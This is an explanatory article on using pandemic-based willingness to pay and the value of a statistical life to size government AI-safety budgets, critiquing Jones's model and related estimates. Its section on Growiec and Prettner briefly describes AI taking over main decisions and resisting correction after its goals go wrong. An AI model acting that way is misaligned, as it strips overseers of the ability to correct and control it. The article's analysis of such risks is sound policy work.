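# Can willingness to pay for pandemic preparedness set government budgets against AI catastrophe?

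## What it means to carry a pandemic budget over to AI

Governments stockpile vaccines and fund laboratories that monitor for new viruses to protect against pandemics that may never come. When a pandemic does arrive, they accept heavy losses of output to slow it. Some economists and philosophers now propose that governments spend on a similar scale to prevent an AI catastrophe, meaning an event, caused by AI systems or by people misusing them, that kills a large share of humanity. Part of their argument is that if societies have given up so much to reduce deaths from a virus, they should be ready to give up comparable sums for AI safety (the research, testing and controls that might make an AI catastrophe less likely).

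The comparison between AI and pandemics reached a wide public on 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and professors who study pandemics; no leader of Meta had signed. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, argued that the public had given pandemics little attention before Covid-19, so it was not too early to build institutions for AI. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 70 percent of 1,001 US voters agreed with the statement in July 2023, as did about 40 percent of 273 Harvard undergraduates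 in 2024.

It is easy to agree with the sentence because it contains no sum of money. Two people can both list AI beside pandemics as a priority, while one thinks it deserves a million dollars and the other a hundred billion. Setting a budget requires some way to put a monetary value on reducing the chance of death.

### Willingness to pay and the value of a statistical life

Economists define willingness to pay as the most that people, or a government acting for them, would give up for a stated reduction in risk. In its *Guidelines for Preparing Economic Analyses*, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2024) similarly defines it as the maximum an individual would voluntarily pay for an improvement. What people actually pay can be much less. A government that spends $5 billion on vaccines may have citizens who would have given $50 billion. A badly run government may also spend more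 than its citizens think the protection is worth. A budget is therefore weak evidence of willingness to pay, though it gives a lower bound if the government chose well.

Suppose that 10,000 people each pay $1,000 to cut their risk of death over the next year by 1 in 10,000. Together they have paid $10 million to prevent one expected death, and economists call that amount the value of a statistical life, or VSL. EPA's *Mortality Risk Valuation*, a set of answers to common questions, explains that the VSL is not what anyone would pay to prevent one person's certain death. EPA's regulations typically lower a person's risk by at most 1 in 1,000 a year, and the VSL applies to changes of about that size.

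Researchers estimate the value of a statistical life from what people do (revealed preference), such as how much extra pay workers demand for dangerous jobs or what buyers spend on smoke detectors, and from what people tell surveys they would pay (stated preference). EPA's default value, $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, came from 26 studies, 21 of them on wages and job risk. The US Department of Transportation now uses $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012, because prices and real incomes have risen. A figure of $10 million or more is thus ordinary among US agencies, though not beyond dispute. Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026) describes how EPA, in a January 2026 rule on turbine emissions, stopped putting money values on avoided health harms. The agency argued that such values conveyed more certainty than the evidence warranted,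 and said it would look for other techniques. That objection would apply more strongly to any dollar figure for AI, which lacks the decades of data available on air pollution.

The value of a statistical life (VSL) is harder to apply to very large risks. At a VSL of $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's output per head in the United States. Few households could pay that much at once. EPA expects what people would pay for a protection to be close to what they would accept to go without it only when both amounts are small relative to household wealth and people can find substitutes, and survival has no substitute. The problem eases, however, if a safety programme removes only part of the risk. A programme that cut a 1 percent chance of death by one-twentieth would lower each person's risk by 1 in 2,000, which is well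 inside the range where economists routinely use the VSL.

### Four links between a risk and a budget

Any safety budget that claims to pass a cost-benefit test rests on four quantities: the probability of the event, the deaths if it happens, the share of the risk that the money removes, and the value of preventing one death. Multiplied together, they give the expected benefit:

expected benefit = *p* × *D* × *e* × *v*

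Here *p* is the probability, *D* the number of deaths, *e* the effectiveness of the spending (the share of the risk it removes) and *v* the VSL. The programme passes if the product at least equals its cost.

An invented country of 100 million people faces a 1 percent chance, over the next decade, of an event that would kill 10 million of them. With a VSL of $10 million, the expected loss is 0.01 × 10 million × $10 million, or $1 trillion. A programme that costs $10 billion and removes 5 percent of the risk brings $50 billion of expected benefit. It would break even if it removed only 1 percent of the risk, lowering the probability from 1 percent to 0.99 percent. This drop of 0.01 percentage points is the break-even risk reduction, the smallest that justifies the cost. It is useful when nobody knows *e*, because we can judge whether the programme could plausibly achieve it without knowing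 how well the programme works.

Pandemic experience can fill in some of these quantities for AI. The value of a statistical life (VSL), which measures how people trade money against a lower chance of dying, carries over most readily. Someone who would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of death from a virus has some reason to pay about as much to avoid the same chance of death from an AI system. The value would need adjusting if people care how they die or how many others die with them.

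Estimates of deaths from pandemics apply only partly to AI. Past pandemics give a fair idea of what a new pathogen could do, including one designed with AI help, but not of what would happen if AI systems escaped human control and killed everyone.

The other two quantities hardly carry over. How often a new virus spreads from animals to people has no bearing on how likely an AI system is to escape its developers' control, and vaccine research does not make an AI system safer to run. The same countermeasures protect against both risks only where AI helps someone cause a pandemic.

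Applying a whole pandemic budget to AI requires much stronger assumptions than applying only the value of a statistical life (VSL) behind it. A government that spends $10 billion a year on pandemics may believe that they are frequent and hard to prevent, or that they are rare and easy to prevent. An observer who sees only the total cannot tell which. Anyone who applies that total to AI has to assume that the probability of an AI catastrophe, its death toll and the effectiveness of spending to prevent it multiply to the same product as they do for pandemics. Applying only the VSL avoids this assumption, but the other inputs then have to come from evidence about AI.

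### Spending before a catastrophe and during one

Pandemic spending also comes in two kinds. Preparedness spending pays for measures taken before a catastrophe to make it less likely or less deadly, such as surveillance and vaccine stockpiles. Response spending includes both the money spent and the output given up once the catastrophe is under way.

The best-known argument from pandemics to AI relies on the cost of responding to a pandemic rather than preparing for one. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) takes as its benchmark the roughly 4 percent of GDP that the United States lost during Covid-19, against a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. No legislature appropriated that 4 percent, and much of it came from individuals who cut back their own activity and got a good part of the protection themselves. Economists use "appropriability" for the degree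 to which those who pay for a protection receive its benefit. It was fairly high for a household avoiding infection, but it is low for a taxpayer in one country who funds AI safety research that would protect everyone on Earth. Jones also writes that there is little sense that the 4 percent was the optimal amount.

Willingness to pay also depends on timing. During a pandemic, *p* equals 1 because the event has already happened. Before one, any payment has to reflect the chance that it never comes. Suppose a society would give up 4 percent of a year's output to blunt a pandemic already spreading, and expects one such pandemic every fifty years. Ignoring risk aversion, it should pay at most 0.08 percent of output a year for a programme that gives the same protection in advance. Spending the full 4 percent each year on preparedness would be fifty times that limit.

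Jones avoids that error. His figure for AI, a 1 percent chance that everyone dies, already includes the probability that the event occurs, so he can fairly compare it with the 0.3 percent risk of death that Covid-19 posed to a person living through it. But the benchmark doesn't show how effective it is to spend money on AI in advance. People in 2020 had a crude method that worked, keeping away from each other. AI safety spending is nearly all preparedness, and if an event killed everyone quickly, there would be no time to spend money on a response.

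### Benefit transfer and its conditions

Economists call moving a valuation from one setting to another "benefit transfer". For AI, this means using a willingness to pay found for one risk to set spending on another. Benefit transfer is routine because original studies take time and money, and EPA uses it more often than any other method to put money values on benefits. The setting that produced the estimate is the "study case" and the new decision is the "policy case". An analyst describes the policy case, picks study cases, transfers the values and reports the result. In the simplest version, the analyst multiplies. If one study found that households would pay $20 for a one-point gain in water quality, a policy that brings a three-point gain is valued at $60 per household. EPA considers this useful for a first, order-of-magnitude estimate but wants final estimates to rest on more than one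 number from one study.

EPA asks for similarity in three respects, and a transfer from Covid-19 to AI meets some of them better than others. First, the two cases should value the same good, at a similar scale and with similar substitutes available. Both offer a lower chance of dying, but people could take steps to shield themselves from the virus, which they couldn't do against an event that kills everyone. Second, the starting level of risk and the size of the change should match. A 1 percent risk spread over ten years is about 1 in 1,000 a year, near the top of the range that VSL studies cover, while a 10 percent risk would be far above it. Third, the people affected should be alike. The transfer does well here because the same citizens face both risks and pay for protection against both.

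The agency also advises against transfer where the contexts differ greatly, where the good is unique (its example is a national park), where the size of the change differs substantially, or where the estimate predates an event and the policy follows it. Jones's Covid-19 benchmark has the reverse of this last mismatch, because people gave up the output during the event and the AI budget would come before one. EPA took these warnings from the 2023 edition of Circular A-4, the White House budget office's guide to regulatory analysis. Although *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (2025) notes that the office rescinded that edition in February 2025 and went back to the 2003 one, the reasoning behind the warnings still holds.

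Someone who applies these conditions strictly might reject the transfer altogether. But a benefit that no one quantifies effectively counts as zero in the total, and EPA holds that zero is rarely the best estimate even for highly uncertain benefits. EPA adds that people might pay more to avoid a severe harm of very uncertain probability than a milder harm whose probability they know better. Economists call uncertainty about the probability itself ambiguity, and there is a lot of it about AI catastrophe. A pandemic-based figure for AI is best treated as a scoping estimate, which can show whether a budget should be in the millions or the billions but is too rough to set the exact amount.

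### Where the two risks differ

Five differences bear on the transfer:

- Pandemics have a frequency record. No AI catastrophe has occurred, so its probability has to come from forecasts.
- Scientists know how viruses spread and kill. They disagree about how, or whether, an AI system would come to do so.
- Researchers have tested vaccines and distancing against real outbreaks, whereas no one has tried an AI safety measure against the event it is supposed to prevent.
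- The worst recorded pandemics left most people alive. Some AI scenarios leave no one, and they also remove every future generation.
- A natural pandemic has no author, but companies build AI systems, and a government could make them pay. Gilson (2026), in an account of Jones's work for Stanford's business school, reports his suggestion of a tax on GPUs, the chips that run AI, to fund safety research. Jones doubts that the companies will slow down unprompted, since each gains by racing whatever the others do.

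The first two differences make *p* hard to know, and the third makes *e* hard to know. The fourth raises *D*. The last does not change the expected benefit but affects who should pay, so a strong case for spending on AI safety is not necessarily an equally strong case for spending tax money on it.

### What "justify", "understate" and "overstate" mean

Suppose that pandemic practice points to an AI safety budget of $10 billion for the invented country above, where the expected loss is $1 trillion. That budget as a whole is justified if, with all four quantities estimated from evidence about AI, it would remove at least 1 percent of the risk and so return at least its cost. It is too low if an eleventh billion would remove more than another 0.1 percent of the risk, and so return more than $1 billion. It is too high if the tenth billion would remove less than 0.1 percent.

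A budget can pass the first test and still be too large if the benefits of the early billions outweigh the waste in the later ones. Because the quantities multiply, errors can also cancel. If an AI catastrophe were ten times as likely as the pandemic behind the budget, and AI safety money a tenth as effective, the pandemic rate would be about right by coincidence.

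## From the Covid-19 response to an AI budget: the Jones model

Dividing the two Covid-19 figures, a loss of 4 percent of GDP and a mortality risk of 0.3 percent, gives a price of roughly 13 percent of a year's GDP for each percentage point of risk. At that price, a 1 percent chance that AI kills everyone would justify spending 13 percent of one year's GDP, or 1.3 percent a year for a decade. A 10 percent chance would justify spending more than a year's GDP.

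Jones never makes this calculation. He calls the pandemic a "quite suggestive benchmark", acknowledges that the analogy has many limitations, and uses it to argue that economists can model the risk from AI as they modelled the risk from the virus. He bases his own budget on a $10 million value of a statistical life (VSL), which makes avoiding a 1 percent risk of death worth $100,000 a person. GDP per person is about $85,000, so this is about 118 percent of a year's GDP per percentage point of risk, nine times the Covid-19 price.

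There are two good reasons not to rely on the crude price. First, the 0.3 percent measures deaths that happened even though people gave up output, but willingness to pay should be compared with the deaths they prevented by doing so. If they prevented as many deaths as occurred, the price is 13 percent of GDP per point. If they prevented a third as many, it is 40 percent. We can't tell which is right from the figures for lost output and deaths alone. Second, some of the output would have been lost even if nobody had tried to avoid infection, because workers fell ill and foreign customers stopped buying.

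The $100,000 exceeds a year's income because it is the value of all the years a person has left, perhaps forty or more. Jones therefore spreads the payment over time, reasoning that if the danger falls within the next 10 to 20 years, people could pay 5 to 10 percent of income annually. That is a ceiling, since it assumes the money removes the whole risk. In his slides for a July 2025 meeting, Jones follows this calculation with the words "Incomplete so far" and asks how effective the spending is, a question his model is meant to answer.

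### The choice between consumption and safety

Jones imagines one representative person with an income *y*, who divides it between consumption *c* and spending on AI safety *x*. Extinction can strike once, at the end of a period lasting *T* years. Its probability, δ(*x*), falls as spending rises. The person chooses *x* to maximise

u(*c*) + (1 − δ(*x*)) × β × *V*, where *c* + *x* = *y*

Here u(*c*) is the satisfaction from consuming now, *V* is the satisfaction from the rest of life if the person survives, and β discounts the future slightly. At the best choice the last dollar does as much good in either use, a requirement that economists call the first-order condition:

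u′(*c*) = −δ′(*x*) × β × *V*

The left side is the satisfaction lost by consuming one dollar less. The right side is the fall in the probability of extinction that the dollar buys, multiplied by the value of the life it protects.

Jones rearranges this in terms of *s*, the share of income spent on safety:

*s* / (1 − *s*) = η × δ × *R*

The elasticity η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. *R* is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. If that life is worth $10 million and average consumption is $56,000 a year, *R* is about 180. Jones sets η at 0.01 and the risk, δ, at 1 percent, which gives 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8 percent of GDP. His July slides also reach 1.8 percent, with an elasticity ten times as high and a risk a tenth as large. For a given *R*, the budget depends only on the product of η and δ, so people who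 disagree about both can still agree on the budget.

In the January 2025 draft, Jones wrote that spending at least 1.8 percent was "likely optimal", and in the March draft that it "could be". The second wording is safer because the elasticity depends on spending. When spending is near zero, raising it by 1 percent barely reduces risk, so the elasticity can be below 0.01. Jones says that the calculation ignores this dependence, and he then specifies how risk responds to spending.

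### The risk function and its three parameters

He assumes that

δ(*x*) = (1 − φ) δ₀ + φ δ₀ exp(−α*x*)

The initial risk δ₀ is the chance of extinction if nobody spends anything, and it corresponds to *p* in the cost-benefit formula. The parameter φ is the largest share of that risk that spending could remove, and α determines how fast the removable part shrinks as spending rises.

Few people have an intuition for α, so Jones expresses it through ξ, the fraction of the removable risk that would disappear if the country spent its entire GDP on safety for one year. Then α = −*T* × ln(1 − ξ), which is close to ξ*T* when ξ is small. If ξ is 0.5, spending one year's GDP halves the removable risk, and spending a second year's GDP halves what remains.

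| Parameter | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Initial risk, δ₀ | 1% | 0 to 2% |
| Share that money can remove, φ | 0.5 | 0 to 1 |
| Effectiveness of one year's GDP, ξ | 0.5 | 0 to 0.99 |
| Value of a life | $10 million | $5 million to $15 million |
| Years until the risk strikes, *T* | 10 | 5 to 20 |

Jones holds the other settings fixed. The baseline gives no weight to future generations. The model discounts the future at about 1 percent a year and assumes that the satisfaction from an extra dollar falls with the square of consumption. Losing another dollar therefore hurts a person four times as much after their consumption has halved, which restrains the budget as it grows.

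None of the settings for effectiveness comes from data. Jones chose 0.5 for both φ and ξ because it is the middle of the possible range, and he ends his slides by asking what evidence there is on how well safety spending works.

### The baseline, step by step

With income set to 1, the risk function turns the first-order condition into

exp(α*s*) = α × φ × δ₀ × *L* × (1 − *s*)²

where *L* is the discounted value of the life that remains when the danger arrives. Jones starts from a 40-year-old with 40 years to live and a life worth $10 million. Ten years later that person has 30 years left, so he scales the value down to $7.5 million. After discounting, *L* is roughly 120 years of consumption.

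For small budgets the equation simplifies to

*s* ≈ φ δ₀ *L* − 1 / (ξ*T*)

The willingness to pay, φδ₀*L*, is the value of removing all of the removable risk. Jones's approximation subtracts an effectiveness term, 1/(ξ*T*), which is larger when spending is less effective. In the baseline, the willingness to pay is 0.5 × 0.01 × 120, or 0.6, and the effectiveness term is 1 / (0.5 × 10), or 0.2, which leaves 0.4, or 40 percent of GDP. Jones points out that the approximation is unreliable at such a large share. The full equation gives 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years, where both sides of the equation equal about 3.

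If the initial risk is 0.5 percent, which Jones describes as roughly the Covid-19 level, the willingness to pay halves to 0.3. The approximation then gives 10 percent of GDP, and the full equation gives 8.3 percent.

### Ten years of cost against one year of income

The 15.8 percent is hard to reconcile with Jones's starting figure of $100,000. At that figure, removing the entire 1 percent risk is worth at most about 12 percent of GDP a year for ten years. In the model, the person pays 15.8 percent a year over the same period to reduce the risk only from 1 percent to 0.67 percent.

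We can check this in dollars. Income in the model equals consumption, about $56,000 a year, so spending 15.8 percent of it for ten years costs each person about $88,000. This lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at a VSL of $10 million. The programme spends about $27 million for each expected death it prevents, though Jones assumed that preventing one is worth $10 million. The other cases he reports have the same problem. The table shows his results for spending and remaining risk, and its last column divides the cost over the whole period by the risk removed.

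| Case | Spending, % of GDP a year | Extinction risk left, % | Cost per expected death prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8 | 0.67 | $27 million |
| Initial risk 0.5% | 8.3 | 0.39 | $42 million |
| Initial risk 2% | 23.2 | 1.20 | $16 million |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9 | 0.93 | $50 million |
| One year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 | 0.93 | $54 million |
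| Value of a life $5 million | 8.3 | 0.78 | $21 million |
| Danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2 | 0.62 | $30 million |
| One future generation counted | 29.5 | 0.56 | $38 million |

The most likely cause is a mismatch of units. Each period in the model lasts ten years, so *y* is ten years' income. Jones defines ξ consistently with this, treating one year's GDP as a tenth of the period's. But he measures the value of life, *L*, in single years of consumption. Measured in ten-year periods, *L* is about 12 and the willingness to pay is 0.06. Subtracting the effectiveness term of 0.2 leaves a negative number, so the best budget is zero.

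The same conclusion follows without the equations. By Jones's definition, spending a year's income of $56,000 per person removes half of the removable risk. If the risk is 1 percent and half of it is removable, that is a reduction of 0.25 percentage points, worth $25,000 at $10 million per life. The first dollars return somewhat more than the average, but with his adjustments for age and discounting, even the first dollar returns only about 42 cents.

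For a ten-year period, the correction means that each of Jones's budgets belongs to a risk ten times as high as the one he attached to it. A budget of 8.3 percent of GDP is right for a risk of 5 percent, and 15.8 percent for a risk of 10 percent. Spending becomes worthwhile once the risk passes about 2.4 percent. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question, and anyone who accepts those figures for the coming decade can still defend a very large budget. Counting one future generation also justifies spending at a 1 percent risk, though the best budget is then about 5 percent of GDP instead of 29.5 percent.

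The claim that a selfish public facing a 1 percent risk should spend many percent of GDP fails. Spending 1 percent of GDP for ten years costs each person about $8,500. At $10 million per life, that spending breaks even if it reduces the risk by 0.085 percentage points, about one-twelfth of the 1 percent. On Jones's baseline settings, it would achieve less than half that reduction.

The main findings have nonetheless stayed the same across versions. The published book chapter, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025), keeps the 4 percent, 0.3 percent and $100,000 figures in its abstract, along with the conclusion that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year is justified in most scenarios. The abstract differs from the March draft mainly in placing the risk over "the next decade or two" rather than the next decade. The July slides repeat the draft's simulation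 results. Gilson's January 2026 account also gives them in round numbers and puts 1 percent of GDP at more than $310 billion a year.

### When the best budget is nothing

Jones also asks when people should spend nothing at all. They should if the very first dollar does more good as consumption than as safety, which means that u′(*y*) exceeds −δ′(0) × β × *V*. Differentiating the risk function at zero spending gives −δ′(0) = αφδ₀. Replacing α with ξ*T* then turns the condition into

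ξ*T* × willingness to pay < 1

In the baseline, this product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3, which is above 1. A fivefold cut in ξ lowers it to 0.6, and the best budget drops to zero. A fivefold cut in φ has the same effect, because φ enters the willingness to pay. If the initial risk is 0.1 percent, the product is 0.3. Overestimating any of these inputs threefold is therefore about enough to eliminate the whole budget. With consistent units, *T* drops out of the condition, and the product is 0.3 even with the baseline inputs.

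The optimal budget also changes abruptly near the threshold. Jones's optimum is 5.9 percent of GDP when money can remove 20 percent of the risk and zero when it can remove 10 percent. This happens because he models risk with a single exponential curve, which makes the hundredth billion dollars almost exactly as useful as the first. The model therefore has little room for a modest programme that pays for only a few cheap and effective measures. If such measures exist, a budget of a few billion dollars could pass a cost-benefit test even where the model gives zero.

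The exponential curve also never slopes upward, so it excludes the possibility that spending increases the risk. In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion titled *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude, or factors of ten), a commenter asks how much risk reduction per dollar Jones assumed. The commenter would also worry about any government that suddenly spent $100 billion a year, since many people in AI safety already accuse one another of increasing the danger. The economist Joshua Gans, in *I think we will be ok*, doubts that money is the relevant tool, arguing that the only known way to reduce the risk is to slow AI development sharply. The cost would then be lost output, as it was during Covid-19.

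### The simulations

Because the parameters are so uncertain, Jones ran the model 10 million times, drawing new values each time from the ranges in the first table. The best budget averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was zero in 33.1 percent of runs, at least 1 percent of GDP in 65.1 percent, and in between in the rest. When he widened the range for the initial risk to between 0 and 10 percent, the average rose to 20.7 percent of GDP and zero was best in 12.8 percent of runs. When he counted one future generation, the average was 18.4 percent.

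The average of 8.1 percent should not be read as a recommended budget, because in each run the person chooses the best budget knowing the true risk and the true effectiveness of the money. A government knows neither and has to pick one budget for all possible cases, so it should look for the budget that does best on average across them, which may not be 8.1 percent.

With consistent units, the first dollar returns about 50 cents when averaged over Jones's ranges, and spending is worthwhile in roughly 15 percent of runs, compared with 67 percent in his results. If the risk could be anywhere up to 10 percent, the first dollar returns about $2.60 on average, so a government that didn't know the true parameters should spend. The case for a large budget therefore depends heavily on whether risks well above 2 percent deserve serious weight.

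### Whose spending was the 4 percent?

Jones concedes that the 4 percent may not have been the right amount, notes that the pandemic was short, and offers a figure for what the right amount might have been. In *Trading Off Consumption and Covid-19 Deaths*, Robert Hall, Jones and Peter Klenow (2020) estimated how much society would pay to avoid the deaths from the virus. Jones reports that, using an early mortality estimate of 0.44 percent, they found a willingness to pay of 28 percent of GDP. That is about 64 percent of GDP per percentage point of risk, five times the price that the actual loss implies.

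The gap between 28 and 4 percent doesn't prove that Americans did too little, because the 28 percent would pay for avoiding the whole pandemic, while the 4 percent prevented only some of the deaths. The 28 percent and the AI budget also don't support each other, since both come from the same reasoning about the value of life. Hall, Jones and Klenow multiplied that value by a mortality rate, and Jones does the same for AI with an extra factor for effectiveness. Their price per percentage point of mortality is lower than the 118 percent Jones uses for AI, most likely in part because Covid-19 killed mainly old people, who had fewer years to lose than the victims of an event that killed people of every age.

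Whether governments or individuals chose to give up the 4 percent also matters when applying the figure to a public budget. Gilson attributes the loss to lockdowns and other public health measures. Jones attributes it to individuals who limited their own activity, and cites Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson (2021), whose *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion* supports that reading. Goolsbee and Syverson used mobile phone records of visits to more than two million American businesses, and compared neighbouring places that had different rules but belonged to the same local economy. Customer visits fell by 60 percentage points, of which legal restrictions accounted for only 7. Visits had begun to fall before the orders took effect, and they fell further where more people had died.

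Visits to shops aren't GDP, so these proportions don't apply exactly to the 4 percent. But if most of the loss was voluntary, it mainly measures what people would give up to protect themselves and those close to them. Because people who pay for AI safety capture little of the benefit, a person might reasonably have stayed home from a restaurant in 2020 and still vote against an AI safety tax. The loss can also understate what a government would accept, because people who stay home for their own sake leave out the benefit to everyone they would have infected. A government that counted that benefit would have accepted a larger loss.

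### What the pandemic figure contributes

Neither the 4 percent nor the 0.3 percent appears in Jones's equations. Removing the pandemic from the paper would not change the 15.8 percent, the simulations or the condition for spending nothing. Covid-19 is a plausibility check for readers who find spending 5 percent of GDP absurd, since the country recently gave up almost as much to limit a smaller danger.

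Using the pandemic figure as an input would undermine Jones's conclusion. At $85,000 of GDP per person, 4 percent is $3,400, and dividing this by a 0.3 percent risk gives a value of about $1.1 million per life. This is close to the $750,000 that Gans reports Judy Chevalier derived from spending on asteroid defence. Replacing the baseline's $10 million with $1.1 million lowers the product in Jones's condition for spending nothing from 3 to about 0.3, so the best budget is zero even in his own units.

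That result is a poor guide to what lives are worth, because the crude price is based on deaths that happened rather than deaths prevented. It does show a tension in the argument, though. The pandemic makes a large sacrifice look normal, but on the simplest reading, Covid-19 behaviour implies a value of life about a ninth of the one that makes the model produce large budgets. If we trust the VSL, we don't need the pandemic figure, which on its own would imply a much smaller budget than Jones's.

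### Growiec and Prettner's higher estimates

Growiec and Prettner (2026) reach a stronger conclusion than Jones by a related route in *The Economics of p(doom)* ("p(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI destroys humanity). They consider AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people and ask how much a planner acting for humanity would pay to eliminate the risk from it. They find that even a low probability of catastrophe justifies very large sums. In a summary on the forum LessWrong, also called *The Economics of p(doom)*, they describe the justified resources as "really massive". In some cases where the risk can't be eliminated, the planner would rather not develop the technology at all.

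The risk they model can strike more than once. For Jones, the danger passes after one period and the survivors are safe. In Growiec and Prettner's account people can lose control to an AI whose goals are wrong from the start, or to one whose goals are right at first and which later resists correction. They write the total probability as

p(doom) = *p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ + *p*₁*p*₂(1 − *p*₃)*p*₄

where *p*₁ is the chance that such AI arrives, *p*₂ that it takes over the main decisions, *p*₃ that its goals are wrong, and *p*₄ that it can't be corrected if its goals go wrong later. If each is one half, the total is about 19 percent. They stress that no one has yet asked experts for these four probabilities, and that their own values are illustrations. Because some of the danger arrives late, money spent in the first decade may leave much of it in place.

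Their estimates also depend on how quickly the satisfaction from extra consumption declines. In earlier work that Jones summarises in his slides, AI raises growth to 10 percent a year but carries a one-time risk of killing everyone. If satisfaction rises with the logarithm of consumption, people accept a 33 percent risk of extinction in return for the growth. If it levels off faster, they accept 2 percent or less. Growiec and Prettner prefer the second assumption, under which satisfaction has an upper limit, so no amount of growth can make up for a substantial chance of extinction. They report that willingness to pay for safety stays high even under the first assumption. They also advise caution with the whole method, because how people spread consumption over their lives may reveal little about how much extinction risk humanity would accept.

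Their figure also measures something different from Jones's 15.8 percent. It is a payment that brings the risk to zero, so it corresponds to Jones's willingness to pay if spending could remove all the risk, before he lowers it to account for limited effectiveness. It is an upper limit on what complete safety could be worth. A government can't buy complete safety at any known price, and how much it should spend depends on how much of the risk each further billion removes.

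## The same cost-benefit test applied to a pandemic programme and an AI programme

A government can run a cost-benefit test without a curve relating spending to risk. It can list some measures, add up their cost, estimate how much risk they remove and compare the benefit with the cost. *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, does this for nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters in the United States. Shulman and Thornley write partly for longtermists, people especially concerned that humanity's long-term future goes well. Longtermists often argue for preventing catastrophes because extinction would stop an enormous number of future people from ever living. Many voters reject the premise of this argument, so the paper leaves it out. It counts only American deaths and values them as US agencies value road deaths.

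### The package

Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They expect their package of measures to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the chance of such a catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.

World population should stay below 9 billion until 2035, so an American's chance of dying in such an event is at least 5 in 9. The package therefore cuts each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points, which saves 181,500 expected lives across 330 million people. At $7 million each, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range for 2021, saving those lives is worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley assume that the government pays the full cost at the start and receives all the benefit at the end of the decade. Discounting at 7 percent a year, the highest rate US regulators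 use, reduces the benefit to $646 billion, or about $1.60 for each dollar spent.

About 80 percent of the life-years saved would go to Americans already alive, so the package passes the cost-benefit test even if only they are counted. At $100,000 per year of healthy life, a value used in medicine, the benefit is $412 billion and the package only just passes. At the older medical threshold of $50,000, the package as a whole would fail, though Shulman and Thornley believe many of its parts would still pass. With the department's main figure of $11.8 million per life, a 3 percent discount rate and a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, which they consider a better estimate than 0.1, the benefit is about $8 trillion, or 20 times the cost.

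Nearly all of these settings are cautious, but no data support the assumed risk reduction of 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine an enormous set of worlds that differ in whatever we are uncertain about, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. This illustrates the claim but is not evidence for it. They put the total risk at about 1.85 percent a decade, so a reduction of 0.1 points would remove about 5 percent of it, and their preferred figure of 0.5 points would remove more than a quarter. On the cautious settings, the package has to reduce the risk by at least 0.062 points to break even.

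### Where the $319.6 billion goes

The $400 billion is a rounded-up ceiling. The items they list add up to $319.6 billion.

| Item | Cost over ten years |
|---|---|
| Biodefence plans in the Biden administration's 2023 budget, extended from five years to ten | $176.4 billion |
| Nucleic Acid Observatory, a proposed network to watch rivers and wastewater for new pathogens | $122.4 billion |
| A larger budget for the Biological Weapons Convention | $0.8 billion |
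| Measures against nuclear war | up to $10 billion |
| AI safety and governance | up to $10 billion |

About $300 billion, or 94 percent of the money, goes to pandemics and at most 3 percent to AI, but AI accounts for more than half of the total risk in the estimates Shulman and Thornley start from. Those estimates come from the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the risk over the next century at 10 percent for AI, 3 percent for engineered pandemics and 5 percent for full-scale nuclear war. Spread evenly over ten decades, these come to about 1.05, 0.3 and 0.5 percent a decade.

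The largest risk can consistently get the smallest budget, because the VSL is the same on every line of the table but what the money can buy, and at what price, differs. Building and running the stations of a monitoring network would cost an estimated $10.4 billion a year. For AI, Shulman and Thornley name research on making systems do what people intend, research on understanding how the systems work, and work on rules and institutions. They don't itemise any of it, and say only that it "might cost up to $10 billion". The same value of life, used in the same calculation, therefore leads to a pandemic budget thirty times the AI budget. Applying the pandemic total to AI would raise the AI budget thirtyfold without any new evidence about AI.

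Testing the package as a whole also doesn't show which parts are worth their cost. On the cautious settings, the pandemic items need to lower the chance of a global catastrophe by about 0.046 percentage points, which is 15 percent of Ord's risk for engineered pandemics. The AI item needs to lower it by only 0.0015 points, or about 1 in 65,000, which is about 0.15 percent of his AI risk. The pandemic items probably need to remove less than 15 percent of the risk, because Ord counts only pandemics from which humanity never recovers, and Shulman and Thornley expect the risk of 5 billion deaths to be greater. Even so, the pandemic items look like the expensive part of the package, and they would be hard to justify on global catastrophes alone.

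### A fallback that only the pandemic programme has

Shulman and Thornley have another way to defend the pandemic items, which they test again in a footnote against pandemics about as damaging as Covid-19. Using an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, they value a cut of 0.2 percentage points in the yearly chance of another such pandemic at $32 billion a year. The pandemic items cost about $30 billion a year. Events as bad as Covid-19 have happened about once a century, which suggests a yearly risk of 1 percent, so the programme would have to remove about a fifth of that risk. Shulman and Thornley think this "seems easily achievable".

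The margin is thin, but the $16 trillion is probably too low. It assumed 625,000 American deaths, and the confirmed toll has since passed 1.2 million. It also covers much besides deaths, since 625,000 lives at $10 million each come to only $6.25 trillion. The weak point is the claim that the programme would remove a fifth of the risk, which is again a judgement. The probability comes from past events, so someone who dismisses an engineered pandemic killing billions as science fiction can still support the whole $300 billion.

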